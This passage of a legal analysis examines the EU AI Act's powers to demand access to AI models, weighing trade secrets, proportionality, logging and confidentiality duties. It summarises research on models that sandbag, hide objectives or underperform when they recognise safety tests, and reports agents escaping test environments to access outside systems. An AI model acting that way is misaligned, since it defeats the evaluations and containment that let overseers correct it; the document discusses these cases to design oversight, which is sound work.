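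Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, but fairly weakly. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a rule that made a broadcaster with exclusive football rights let its competitors show short extracts in their news programmes, for no more than the cost of providing access. It also accepted that authorities may limit this freedom in a broad range of ways in the public interest. An inspection by an official who must keep the results confidential takes much less from a company than having to give its product to a competitor.

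Article 17 of the Charter protects property, including intellectual property. Whether a trade secret counts as property under that article is debatable, since the Trade Secrets Directive creates no exclusive right. Even if it does, a Commission test does not itself deprive the provider of anything, because the provider still owns the model and can still sell it and keep it secret. The provider's main concern is the risk of a leak, which would destroy much of the value of the weights. The strength of that objection depends on how likely a leak is under the form of access used.

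Article 52(1) allows a limit on any of these rights only if the limit has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, is proportionate and genuinely serves a recognised public interest. In its 2022 ruling on Poland's challenge to the EU's rules on copyright filters, the Court accepted that legislators may use open wording so that a law can adapt to different situations and keep up with change. This weakens an argument a provider might make, that "further appropriate technical means" is too vague to count as a basis in law, and an access decision then makes that wording specific.

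In an argument about proportionality, a provider that proposes a milder method has to show that the method would serve the purpose about as well. API access would reveal less of the company's material, but the provider also has to show that the Commission could learn what it needs to know that way, which is an empirical claim.

### What testing through an API misses

The evidence suggests that evaluators with only ordinary API access miss some important things, but it does not show that they need a copy of the weights.

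One example is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it could. Uuk quotes the preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. METR described its set-up as "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and noted that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. This is good evidence against relying on a standard API, but weaker evidence for his claim about weights, because the reasoning is text that a provider can send through an API along with the answer.

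Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made a more direct comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting known flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to train chatbots. They then asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate the model. The three teams with the weights and the training data all found the goal. The fourth, which could only use the model through an API, failed. One team is a very small sample, and the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so we cannot tell how much the weights alone contributed.

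In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password would see only the weak performance. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on a few high-quality examples of correct work, the hidden ability often came back in full. Sometimes this also unlocked other abilities unrelated to the examples.

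In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had a red team prepare five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions. A blue team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests of the models' outputs failed when a model imitated a weaker one well enough, and methods that examined the models' internals were more promising but still limited. Fine-tuning on a single correct example consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

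BSA claimed that the AI Office could fully achieve its aims with controlled API access, joint testing or secure environments. For sandbagging, that is plausible only if evaluators can fine-tune the model, which BSA treated as excessive. But fine-tuning doesn't require the Commission to take the weights away, because the provider can run the training on its own machines with examples that the Commission supplies.

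These studies also have limits. In all three, researchers deliberately built in the hidden behaviour, and a model that developed it on its own might hide it differently. The models were also much weaker than those on the market in late 2026. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning becomes less reliable when nobody can write good enough examples, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds any human expert's. This problem is much more realistic now than it was in 2024.

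An API is enough for many other purposes, such as finding out whether a model gives customers usable instructions for making a nerve agent. To test that, the Commission should prompt the model as a customer would. The evidence for deeper access is strongest where the Commission wants to rule out a behaviour, because a model that passes a thousand tests might still fail the next one.

### Between an API and a copy

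Evaluators mostly need deep access to a model, which a provider can give without handing over a copy, the industry's main fear. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for evaluations that go deeper than an API allows, and examine how to protect both the provider's model and the evaluator's work when evaluations are done remotely. Three arrangements seem most relevant to a decision about access.

**Structured access** gives evaluators an interface that can return activations as well as text, accept fine-tuning jobs or let them switch off a safeguard, while the weights stay with the provider. The provider controls what each command can do, so it can block anything that would amount to downloading the model. But evaluators can run only the experiments the interface allows, and a provider with something to hide has a reason to design it poorly.

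**On-site testing** gives evaluators a computer on the provider's premises and a separate copy of the model to work on. They can write their own experiments, and the provider can check that nobody leaves with a disk. It requires more staff time and travel. The provider may also be able to see what the evaluators are doing.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The provider loads its encrypted weights, the Commission loads its encrypted tests, and only the agreed results come out. This would suit a test the Commission wants to hide from the provider, such as one that draws on classified information about weapons. The hardware can also issue a signed statement of which program it ran, but this does not prove that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. The provider would need to commit to a digital fingerprint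 of the released version, and someone would have to check it. Running a very large model across many protected chips is also harder than running a small one on a single chip.

Both industry associations suggested something similar. CCIA Europe mentioned controlled evaluation environments, and BSA proposed "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody". Their members will find it hard to argue later that such arrangements are disproportionate.

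### Who keeps the logs

Logging is the one issue on which both sides have a strong argument, the provider on security and the Commission on the reliability of the test. Without a record of who accessed its weights, the provider may never find out how they leaked. But if the logs let it read the Commission's questions, it can train the model to answer them, and the next evaluation will be worthless. The Actuarial Association of Europe said that an audit trail also protects the Commission, which may have to prove what it did before it takes action against a provider.

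Separating two kinds of log resolves much of the conflict. The Commission needs the provider to switch off logs of test content, meaning the prompts and answers, while the provider needs to keep logs of who connected, when, and how much data left the building. There is some precedent for not logging test content. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a developer that gave outside testers an API with its safety filters disabled for three to five weeks. To protect the testers' intellectual property, the developer neither logged nor kept their inputs and outputs. The testers shared prompts and answers only where they had agreed to.

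The Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to have logs disabled only "to the extent necessary", so the provider could challenge an order to disable all logs if disabling the content logs would be enough. If even the timing or volume of the traffic would reveal the test, the parties could have someone outside the provider's control keep the records until the evaluation is over. The jointly agreed logging protocol that BSA suggests would allow for this.

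### An example: a model that may be sandbagging

Suppose a company's best model carries systemic risk. Customers report that it finds serious flaws in their software, but it performs like a much weaker model in the company's safety tests for hacking. If the Commission suspects that the model recognises safety tests and underperforms in them, how much access may it demand?

The Commission would normally begin with the company's records. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, the AI Office should already have a report on the model. The code requires the report to include the results of each relevant evaluation, an account of how the company tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation, with more on request. Providing the remaining samples takes the company little effort and reveals little. The samples might settle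 the matter, for instance by showing that the model refused half the tasks or that a software error marked correct answers as wrong.

If the records show no such mistake, more documents will not help much, because they describe how the model behaved in the company's tests, and the issue is whether to believe those tests. The Commission need not show that documents are insufficient when it evaluates a model for systemic risk, but its decision to demand access would be much easier to defend if it explained why they are.

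The Commission could next ask for API access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, with the chains of thought included. Its evaluators would disguise hacking tests as routine debugging work and compare the model's scores on the disguised and undisguised versions. If the model solves 70% of the disguised tasks but only 20% of the same tasks when they look like safety tests, the Commission has strong evidence for its suspicion that the model underperforms when it recognises a test. It probably doesn't need to see anything more sensitive on this point.

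This request is easy to justify because it newly exposes only the reasoning and the unprotected version, and both bear directly on the suspicion. The company could reasonably insist that only named evaluators use that version, and only through a secure connection.

But if the scores are the same, either the model is weak at hacking and the customers exaggerated, or the model recognized the disguised test as a test. The UK contest suggests that evaluators cannot reliably distinguish these cases from outputs alone.

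The Commission now has a specific reason to ask for internal access to the model on the company's premises. It could ask to fine-tune a separate copy of the model on a few correct solutions, repeat the tests, and check the activations for signs that the model treats tests differently from ordinary work. It might also ask for the code that runs and scores the company's own safety tests.

This is suitable because fine-tuning has the best record of restoring hidden performance. It also seems necessary, since the milder method left the question unanswered. The burden is limited to some computing time, a few engineers, and perhaps a month of work. The code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. The weights stay on the company's premises. If the company can offer the same experiments through a structured interface, and the Commission can verify that they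 run on the right model, the company has a good argument that the evaluators need not come.

By the same reasoning, a request for all of the company's training code, or for its plans for the next model, would be excessive, because the evaluators don't need these to investigate the suspicion. They might need to see what the training process rewarded, if that could explain the underperformance, but then the decision should ask for that part and give the reason. The cement companies' case showed that the Commission is most vulnerable to challenge when it demands a lot of information without explaining much of why it needs it.

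Finally, the Commission might want a copy of the weights so that it can run the model on its own computers. Its evaluators would then be fully independent of the company and could take as long as they liked. In this example, though, these advantages add little to what the evaluators could already do on site. The possible harm is much greater, because the company could not undo a theft of the weights. A court would probably find that demanding a copy went further than necessary.

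There is also some doubt about whether a copy would be suitable, since it would serve no purpose if the Commission could not run the model. Running and retraining a frontier model takes a large cluster of specialised chips and people who know how to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 staff in July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had urged the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission can hire outside experts with their own computers, but that puts the weights in yet another place.

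The balance could change if the evaluators discovered that the company had interfered with the on-site tests, for example by giving them a different model from the one it sells or altering the results before they saw them. Testing on the company's machines would then no longer be an equally effective alternative to demanding the model's weights. This is the only situation in which such a demand might be proportionate. Even then, the Commission should first consider using a secure enclave or a machine under independent control, and it would have to show that it could store a copy of the weights safely.

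## How the Commission and its experts must protect what they see

A provider may accept that the Commission can see its trade secrets but still doubt that they would be safe afterwards. To address this concern, EU law places duties on whoever holds the material. These duties cover deliberate disclosure in much more detail than theft, and some apply only once the Commission has opened formal proceedings.

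### From receipt to deletion

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials, even after they leave their jobs, to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, especially information about companies. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006), the General Court held that the duty covers information that only a limited number of people know, if disclosure could cause serious harm and the interest in keeping it secret objectively deserves protection. The company doesn't have to show that secrecy gives the information commercial value, or that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Professional secrecy can therefore cover material that isn't a trade secret, such as a provider's unpublished safety results.

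A duty not to disclose information does little to protect it from hackers. The second sentence of Article 78(2) of the AI Act fills part of this gap by requiring authorities to have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, source code and other files are normally sent to the Commission digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. The signature shows who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it, but does not hide the contents. The Commission may issue technical specifications for sending files, but the regulation does not require encryption. Because the access decision must set the conditions of access, a provider should ask for encryption to be one of them.

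CCIA Europe complained in its *Consultation Response* (2026) that the March draft disregarded Article 78(2). It wanted a strong cybersecurity provision modelled on Article 32 of the GDPR, which lists measures such as encryption and regular testing. The final regulation has no such provision for the Commission's own systems. This omission matters less because Article 78(2) binds the Commission directly, and a 2023 regulation on cybersecurity in the EU institutions also requires it to manage its cybersecurity risks. But a provider cannot learn from either law which machine will hold its weights or who will be able to log in to it, so CCIA Europe had good reason to ask for a stronger provision.

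The duty to delete has no fixed deadline either. The Commission can fine a provider within five years of the conduct in question, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years (or longer if the case goes to court). It could therefore claim to need its evidence for a long time. That is reasonable for test results and the reports that explain them, but much less so for a copy of the weights, which the Commission needs only while running tests. If a court might later want to repeat a test, the provider could keep the tested version and give the Commission a digital fingerprint of the file, so that nobody could swap it for another unnoticed.

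### Independent experts

A provider has more reason to worry about the outside experts the Commission may appoint than about the Commission's own officials. An expert may run a small testing company that depends on contracts from AI developers, and may work for a competitor the next year.

Article 339 of the Treaty refers to officials, committee members and other servants of the EU, so it doesn't obviously cover contractors. But Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation requires experts to comply with Article 339. They must also commit to keeping what they learn confidential and to maintaining appropriate security protocols throughout their appointment. Article 78(2) applies to them too, so they must protect the data against intruders and delete it when they no longer need it.

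Some of these rules respond to criticism of the draft. CCIA Europe had objected that the draft only required the Commission to "take into account" whether an expert had security protocols. It wanted a mandatory, verified requirement and strict rules on deletion. The Commission must now "take into account and assess" the expert's protocols. Read literally, this would still let it appoint an expert whose security it had found to be poor, but that would be hard to defend because the expert could not honestly commit to maintaining protocols that did not exist.

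To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier evaluations the expert did for it, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must also declare their interests, a requirement that Uuk of the Future of Life Institute had found missing from the draft. Twelve months is fairly short. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He did not want to copy that rule immediately, because few people are qualified to evaluate these models and many of them work for the companies that make them.

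The same shortage explains why the regulation does not stop one expert from evaluating several competitors, which CCIA Europe also complains about. The risk is still real, because someone who reads one company's training code and then its rival's a few months later can hardly avoid comparing them.

The lack of limits on experts' later employment is a bigger gap. Uuk recommended barring experts from working for any provider of general-purpose models for 12 months after an appointment. He worried that they might write favourable reports in the hope of being hired, but the ban would also have protected secrets. The Commission did not adopt it. An expert can therefore join a competitor immediately after an evaluation, still bound by confidentiality but remembering what they saw.

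A provider may send the Commission reasoned observations on an expert. This is an improvement on the draft, which CCIA Europe complained gave providers no formal way to object, but providers cannot veto an expert and their observations do not pause the evaluation. The observations must concern the criteria in Article 92(2) of the AI Act, which are expertise in AI, independence from providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The criteria do not include security, although a provider could plausibly argue that an expert who keeps source code on an unencrypted laptop is not diligent.

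The Commission may end an appointment if:

- a material change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence;
- the expert fails to maintain adequate measures to protect confidential information; or
- the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria. (The regulation refers here to paragraph 4 of Article 3 when it means paragraph 5, which is plainly a slip.)

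The standard of proof for the provider's observations is very high. If an expert signs a contract with a competitor halfway through an evaluation, the provider should present this as a change in circumstances, because such a change only has to raise serious doubt. A provider that discovers a conflict of interest dating from before the appointment is in a worse position, though the Commission would be unwise to rely on a report by an expert it had good reason to distrust. Even when one of the grounds exists, the Commission "may" end the appointment but does not have to. Uuk had wanted to require it to do so where an expert's independence was compromised.

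### Companies under investigation and their advisers

When the Commission accuses a provider of breaking the Act, it has to let the provider see the evidence. The provider already knows its own secrets, but it could also see other companies' secrets in the same file. For example, the file might contain another developer's test methods because the Commission compared them with the provider's.

Article 8 of the Implementing Regulation deals with this by giving the accused company's outside advisers more access than the company itself. Once the company has received the Commission's preliminary findings, it may see every document they mention, but with business secrets redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the whole file without redactions, apart from internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. The company must name these advisers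 in advance, and they must not be its employees. They may not pass on what they read, and may use it only for the case and related proceedings. The Commission can also make them read some or all of the documents on its own premises, much as it used a data room in the Meta case.

CCIA Europe called the equivalent article in the draft "overly broad and disproportionate" and wanted access on a need-to-know basis. Its fear that an accused company could obtain a rival's source code is exaggerated, at least under the final text, because the company itself gets only redacted documents. But the association was right that outside advisers see almost everything by default. The Commission can withhold or redact a document they would otherwise see only in exceptional circumstances, when the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance to the defence. A provider whose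 unpublished training code is in a competitor's file should ask for this exception, because a technical expert could use the code.

Another weakness is that Article 8 does not stop advisers from joining the accused company or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the three years after it. Advisers who do so must only tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

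Some risk of this kind is hard to avoid, since a company facing a large fine must be able to test the evidence against it. Businesses that complain about a provider don't need to do this, and Article 8 gives them no access to the file.

### Making a confidentiality claim

Suppose the Commission is investigating company B, and the file contains a report on company A's training methods. Under Article 9, the Commission may ask A which parts are secret and whose secrets they are. Besides justifying each claim, A may have to supply a redacted version of the report and describe each redacted passage without revealing the secrets in it.

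The Commission may still reject the claim, or accept that the information is secret but find an "overriding interest" in disclosing it. Either way, A has a week to object, and the Commission must wait at least another week after any reasoned decision before disclosing the information.

CCIA Europe said that a week to object was too short, particularly where many documents are in dispute, and asked for extensions in large or complex cases. The final text kept the one-week limit. Article 13 of the regulation allows a provider to ask for more time, but it refers to time limits that the Commission sets, and the regulation itself sets this one. A week is enough for a company disputing a few paragraphs, but CCIA Europe's request was sensible for cases with hundreds of disputed documents.

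The week between the decision and the disclosure may be a bigger problem. A company normally has two months to challenge a Commission decision in court, so its secrets could be disclosed long before then unless it immediately asks a judge to suspend the decision. In an earlier dispute over legal advice, described in the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd* (2004), the Commission undertook not to open a sealed envelope until the deadline for going to court had passed. Nothing prevents it from setting a similarly late disclosure date under Article 9.

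Companies should also be careful about what they volunteer. Under Article 9(2), anyone who voluntarily supplies information for formal proceedings agrees that the Commission may grant access to it under Article 8. A provider that hands over code because an access decision requires it is not supplying it voluntarily.

These rules apply to formal proceedings, but the Commission may evaluate a model before opening any, and may never open any. Article 9(1) prohibits the disclosure of secrets that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" under the regulation, which does not cover material from an earlier evaluation. Article 339 of the Treaty, Article 78 of the Act and the rule from the 1986 *Akzo Chemie* case protect that material instead. Under the *Akzo Chemie* rule, the Commission must hear a company and give it time to go to court before showing its business secrets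 to anyone else. These protections are about as strong in substance, but they do not prescribe a form or a timetable.

The position is less clear if the Commission later opens proceedings and adds the evaluation material to the file. On a literal reading, Article 9(1) would still not cover it, leaving the most sensitive material with the least protection. A court would probably avoid that result. Article 9(3) lets the Commission ask for confidentiality claims about any "documents in its file", regardless of when it obtained them, and Article 8 presupposes that the secrets in those documents have been redacted. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by marking what is secret, and explaining why, at the time of the evaluation.

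### Regulators in other countries

The Commission can share some of what it learns with national authorities in the EU, and Article 78(4) preserves its rights to exchange information and issue warnings. Article 78(3) protects information that authorities exchange in confidence, mainly by requiring consultation with the national authority that supplied it. It gives the provider no right to be consulted, even if the secret is the provider's own.

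Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary, complies with international and trade agreements, and takes place under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article does not require them to ask the provider or even to tell it.

For most countries and most information, this is probably harmless. Regulators worried about the same model have good reason to compare results. But if the foreign government owned a large share of a competing AI company, a provider could use the Dutch gas case to argue for a reasoned decision before its training methods were shared with that government. The provider could also rely on the word "necessary". A foreign regulator may need to know that a model helps with cyberattacks, but it is hard to see why the regulator would need the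 code.

### Requests from the public

Under Regulation 1049/2001, anyone who lives in the EU and any company with a registered office there, including competitors, can ask for documents that the Commission holds. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If it is unclear whether the Commission should refuse, it must consult the company that supplied the document.

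*PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020) shows what a provider would have to do to oppose the release of its documents. Another drug company asked the European Medicines Agency for a clinical study report that PTC had submitted to get a medicine approved. The agency redacted a few passages and decided to release the rest. PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential. The Court of Justice held that the agency did not have to apply such a presumption. It also held that a company which objects must explain specifically, before the agency decides, how releasing particular passages would harm it, which PTC had not done.

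A provider might do better than PTC at preventing the release of its documents, because the Commission would hold them for an investigation rather than a product approval. In competition cases, the EU courts let the Commission presume that releasing documents from its investigation file would cause harm, partly because the competition rules already limit who may see that file. The AI Act's rules are similar, so the same presumption may well apply, although no court has decided this. Even if it applies, it could be rebutted, and the Commission may choose not to rely on it.

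In *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Baumeister*, a financial regulation case summarised by Counsel, the Court of Justice held that professional secrecy does not automatically cover all the information a company gives its supervisor. It covers only information that is not public and whose disclosure would be likely to harm the company, a third party or the system of supervision. Closed model weights would easily meet that test, but the fact that an evaluation took place might not.

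The public-access rules might not cover a model's weights. Regulation 1049/2001 applies to documents that an institution holds, so if the Commission tested the model on the provider's machines, it would have no copy to release.

Secrets could also become public through an exception in Article 78(1)(a) of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive. Article 5 mostly protects journalists, whistleblowers and workers who inform their representatives, so it does not suit a regulator well. The exception probably matters most if the Commission wants to warn the public about a dangerous model and cannot do so without revealing something the provider considers secret. Even then, the Commission could usually say that a safeguard fails without publishing the code. The exception also applies only to the AI Act's own duty to protect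 trade secrets, so officials are still bound by Article 339 of the Treaty, which an EU regulation cannot override.

### Better conditions, suspension or damages

These safeguards have gaps, especially in what experts and advisers may do after they have seen a secret. But nothing in Article 92 makes a provider's duty to give access depend on the Commission closing those gaps, or on how well it performs its other duties. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 1964, when Belgium and Luxembourg claimed that the Council's failure to act released them from their obligations. It said, in effect, that they could not take the law into their own hands. That case concerned states, but it would be surprising if companies had more freedom to do so.

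The provider can demand better conditions. Article 78(2) supports a request for a different server if the Commission's is insecure, and the remedy for an expert with ties to a competitor is a different expert. Each complaint has a fairly natural solution that lets the evaluation go ahead.

If the Commission will not agree, the provider can ask the President of the General Court to suspend the decision, or part of it, until the court has ruled. The provider must show that its case is at least arguable and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm without a suspension. Where appropriate, the judge also weighs the interests on both sides.

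The leading authority on secrets is the European Court of Justice's *European Commission v Pilkington Group Ltd* (2013). The Commission had fined a cartel of car-glass makers more than €1.3 billion, including €370 million for Pilkington's group, and wanted to publish a fuller version of its decision. Pilkington objected that this would reveal its customers, sales volumes and price calculations. The President of the General Court suspended publication of that information, and the Commission appealed.

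The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal, but on narrower grounds. Pilkington could not win just by saying that publication would breach its fundamental rights. Financial loss is not normally irreparable, since a company can claim compensation later, but nobody could measure the loss here. Once the information was on the internet, Pilkington would never know how many customers, competitors and suppliers had read it or what they had done with it.

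The order distinguishes this from showing documents to "a limited number of easily identifiable persons" who may use them only for the proceedings. That will make it harder for a provider to stop the Commission from giving its material to a named expert or a competitor's lawyers. Stopping the Commission's own staff from reading material is harder still. In the 2004 *Akzo Nobel* order, the President of the European Court of Justice refused to keep disputed legal documents from officials. Merely reading them would not cause serious and irreparable harm, because the Commission had promised not to show them to third parties and could not use them as evidence if it lost the case.

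Judges can act quickly when the Commission is about to pass on a secret. JD Supra reports that in November 2012 the General Court provisionally stopped the Commission from sending an English court a document containing Alstom's business secrets, which a former customer wanted for a damages claim. But the cable maker Nexans failed to prevent the publication of information in another cartel decision, because the General Court found no urgency in *Nexans France and Nexans v Commission* (2017).

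If a secret has already leaked, the provider can claim damages from the EU. The best-known example involves a person rather than a company. Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, wrote to the Commission in February 1973 to report that his employer was breaking competition law, and asked it not to connect his name with the matter. *The Price of Whistle blowing* (Fabri, 2012) describes how the Commission later gave Roche copies of documents, which the company used to work out who had supplied them. Swiss police arrested Adams on 31 December 1974 and held him until March 1975, according to the *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee* (Donnez, 1980). His wife killed herself after hearing that he might spend 20 years in prison. A Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage.

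In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable because its officials had handled the documents carelessly and, after learning that Roche wanted Adams prosecuted, had not tried to find him and warn him. But the Court halved his damages because he had not told the Commission how to reach him or that the documents could identify him, and because he had gone back to Switzerland. Fabri thinks the reduction was outrageous, since an informant has no right to follow a confidential investigation and has good reason to keep his distance, and it does seem harsh. A provider has far less excuse than Adams did, so it should mark its secrets clearly, warn the Commission about any special danger and keep asking who has them.

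*Adams v Commission* shows that carelessness with confidential material can cost the Commission money, but that the remedy is slow and incomplete. The judgment came almost eleven years after Adams's arrest. The following summer, a British minister was still telling Parliament that she expected the Commission to make an offer (Hansard, *Mr Stanley Adams*, 1986). Fabri quotes an eventual settlement of £200,000, about 40% of what the affair had cost Adams.

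### Stolen weights

The best argument for refusal starts from this weakness in damages. Suppose the Commission orders a provider to copy its best model's weights to a server run by an outside expert, and the provider has good evidence that the server is insecure. If someone steals the weights, no judgment can undo the theft. Compensation paid years later would not repair the provider's business or help anyone harmed with the help of the stolen model.

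The threat is real. In November 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had first detected a cyberattack on its databases on 22 October, then warned users of its EU Academy website that the attackers had taken names and email addresses. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say whether the month-long campaign was under control. Payslip and medical reimbursement systems also went offline, according to a Politico account in The Jerusalem Post's *EU Commission faces major data breach fears after cyberattack*. Neither report mentions the AI Office's evaluation systems, and a training website is a much easier target than a well-guarded machine with no internet connection. But a provider could reasonably ask whether the AI Office has such a machine.

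Another reason damages would be a poor remedy is that the provider would have to prove where the leak came from. The same weights are on its own servers, and perhaps on those of a cloud company. If the Commission had ordered the provider to disable the access logs, the provider would have lost some of its best evidence. The provider could in principle make tiny changes to the Commission's copy, too small to affect the tests, so that it could recognise that copy if it appeared online.

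All this makes a strong case for suspending the transfer. The harm would be of the kind that persuaded the Court in *Pilkington*, because nobody could say how many people had the weights or what they were doing with them. The provider would still have to show that theft was reasonably likely, not just possible. General evidence that hackers attack EU institutions would probably not be enough, but a security audit of the expert's server might be. If the Commission refused to say how it would store the weights, that should count in the provider's favour.

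But the risk that a copy might be stolen doesn't justify refusing all access. The provider could still let evaluators use a machine on its own premises or a secure enclave, where the risk of theft is much closer to the one it already runs every day. A provider that objects to a particular server but promptly offers one of these alternatives has a good chance in court.

Even the more limited refusal is not strictly lawful while the decision stands, so the provider needs to go to a judge before the deadline. The hardest case would be a deadline too short for any judge to act in time. The provider could ask the Commission for an extension, and the Commission would look bad if it said no, since the Court held in *Akzo Chemie* that a company must have a chance to go to court before its secrets reach an outsider. If the Commission insisted anyway, many people would sympathise with a provider that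 withheld the weights for a few more days. The law gives the provider no clear right to do so, but a court might well annul the decision afterwards.

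## Unreleased models, other companies' secrets and foreign law

A provider can also argue that Article 92 of the AI Act does not cover the material, in which case it needs no trade-secret defence. This argument matters most for models still in development, but a provider may make a similar argument about material that another company owns or a foreign government controls.

### Research and testing before release

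Article 2 of the Act contains two exclusions for research, both of which remain after the July 2026 amendments, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion can last for a model's whole life, as it would for a university's model for studying how neural networks store facts. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company's next chatbot is outside the Act only until its launch. Recital 25, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, also treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

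Two incidents in the summer of 2026 started a dispute about how far these exclusions go. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office has since asked both companies for information, which Euronews describes as the first test of the new rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

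Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

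Scannell seems right about this version of the argument. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". OpenAI did not supply Hugging Face with a model, and harm in the EU is not part of the definition.

The Commission could instead rely on the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing, for AI systems, as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather reliable data. An agent that reaches other companies' computers is in the real world, but a developer that believed the agent was in a sealed environment was not running such a trial. The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer knew that the agent could get out.

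Article 2(8) also covers only models that are not yet on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding, in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". This suggests other models had smaller roles. If any of them was already on the EU market, the Commission can evaluate it in the ordinary way, without having to show that an escape counts as a release.

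### Models that a company uses internally

A model that never goes on sale may still fall within the Act if the company puts it to work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act covers most internal use. His reasoning for general-purpose models is roughly this:

1. A provider puts an AI system into service when, among other things, it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
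2. Employees rarely use a bare model. They use it inside a system, for example a coding agent that can edit files and run programs.
3. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

So a model would be on the EU market if an American developer's staff in Dublin used it every day, even if no customer had heard of it.

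But under another sentence of recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, the duties for models "should in any case not apply" to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" seem to limit the sentence he relies on. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models take the narrower approach. They list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market where that use is essential for a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

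A lot therefore depends on what the model does for the company. A model that answers customers' support requests is clearly essential to a service, while one that three researchers are trying out is not. The hard case is a model that writes and tests the code for the company's next commercial model. The Commission could plausibly call it essential because the product might not exist without it, but the provider would reply that customers depend on the finished model, not the one that helped build it. Andrš sensibly warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope, but the Commission can't assume that they are in scope either. A company that lets only its staff in San Francisco use the model has a further argument, because the first step in Pistillo's reasoning requires use in the EU.

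A model doesn't fall within Article 2(6) just because a company calls it a research model. To decide what counts as scientific research, Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, which defines it as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year and treats product development separately. By analogy, Article 2(6) would exempt a model that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it, such as the one with a concealed goal in the Anthropic auditing experiment, but not one meant to improve the company's training methods.

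Pistillo accepts that size is a doubtful test, since CERN's particle collider is enormous but purely scientific. Purpose is a better test, but it can be hard to apply because a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product. The word "sole" helps the Commission, because it means that a model used for both scientific research and product work is not exempt.

### Other versions of a released model

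Once a model is on the market, its provider cannot easily separate it from its other versions. The European Commission's guidelines treat it as a single model from the start of its large pre-training run, the long initial training that gives it its general abilities. Everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model's lifecycle. On this view, a request for access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" would have roughly the following reach:

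| What the Commission wants to test | Does the request reach it? |
|---|---|
| The released model without its safeguards | Yes, because it is the same model |
| A copy saved partway through training | Yes, if it comes from the same pre-training run and the evaluation needs it |
| A smaller model trained to imitate the released one | Unclear, since the guidelines mention this technique as one reason why it is hard to say where a model begins and ends |
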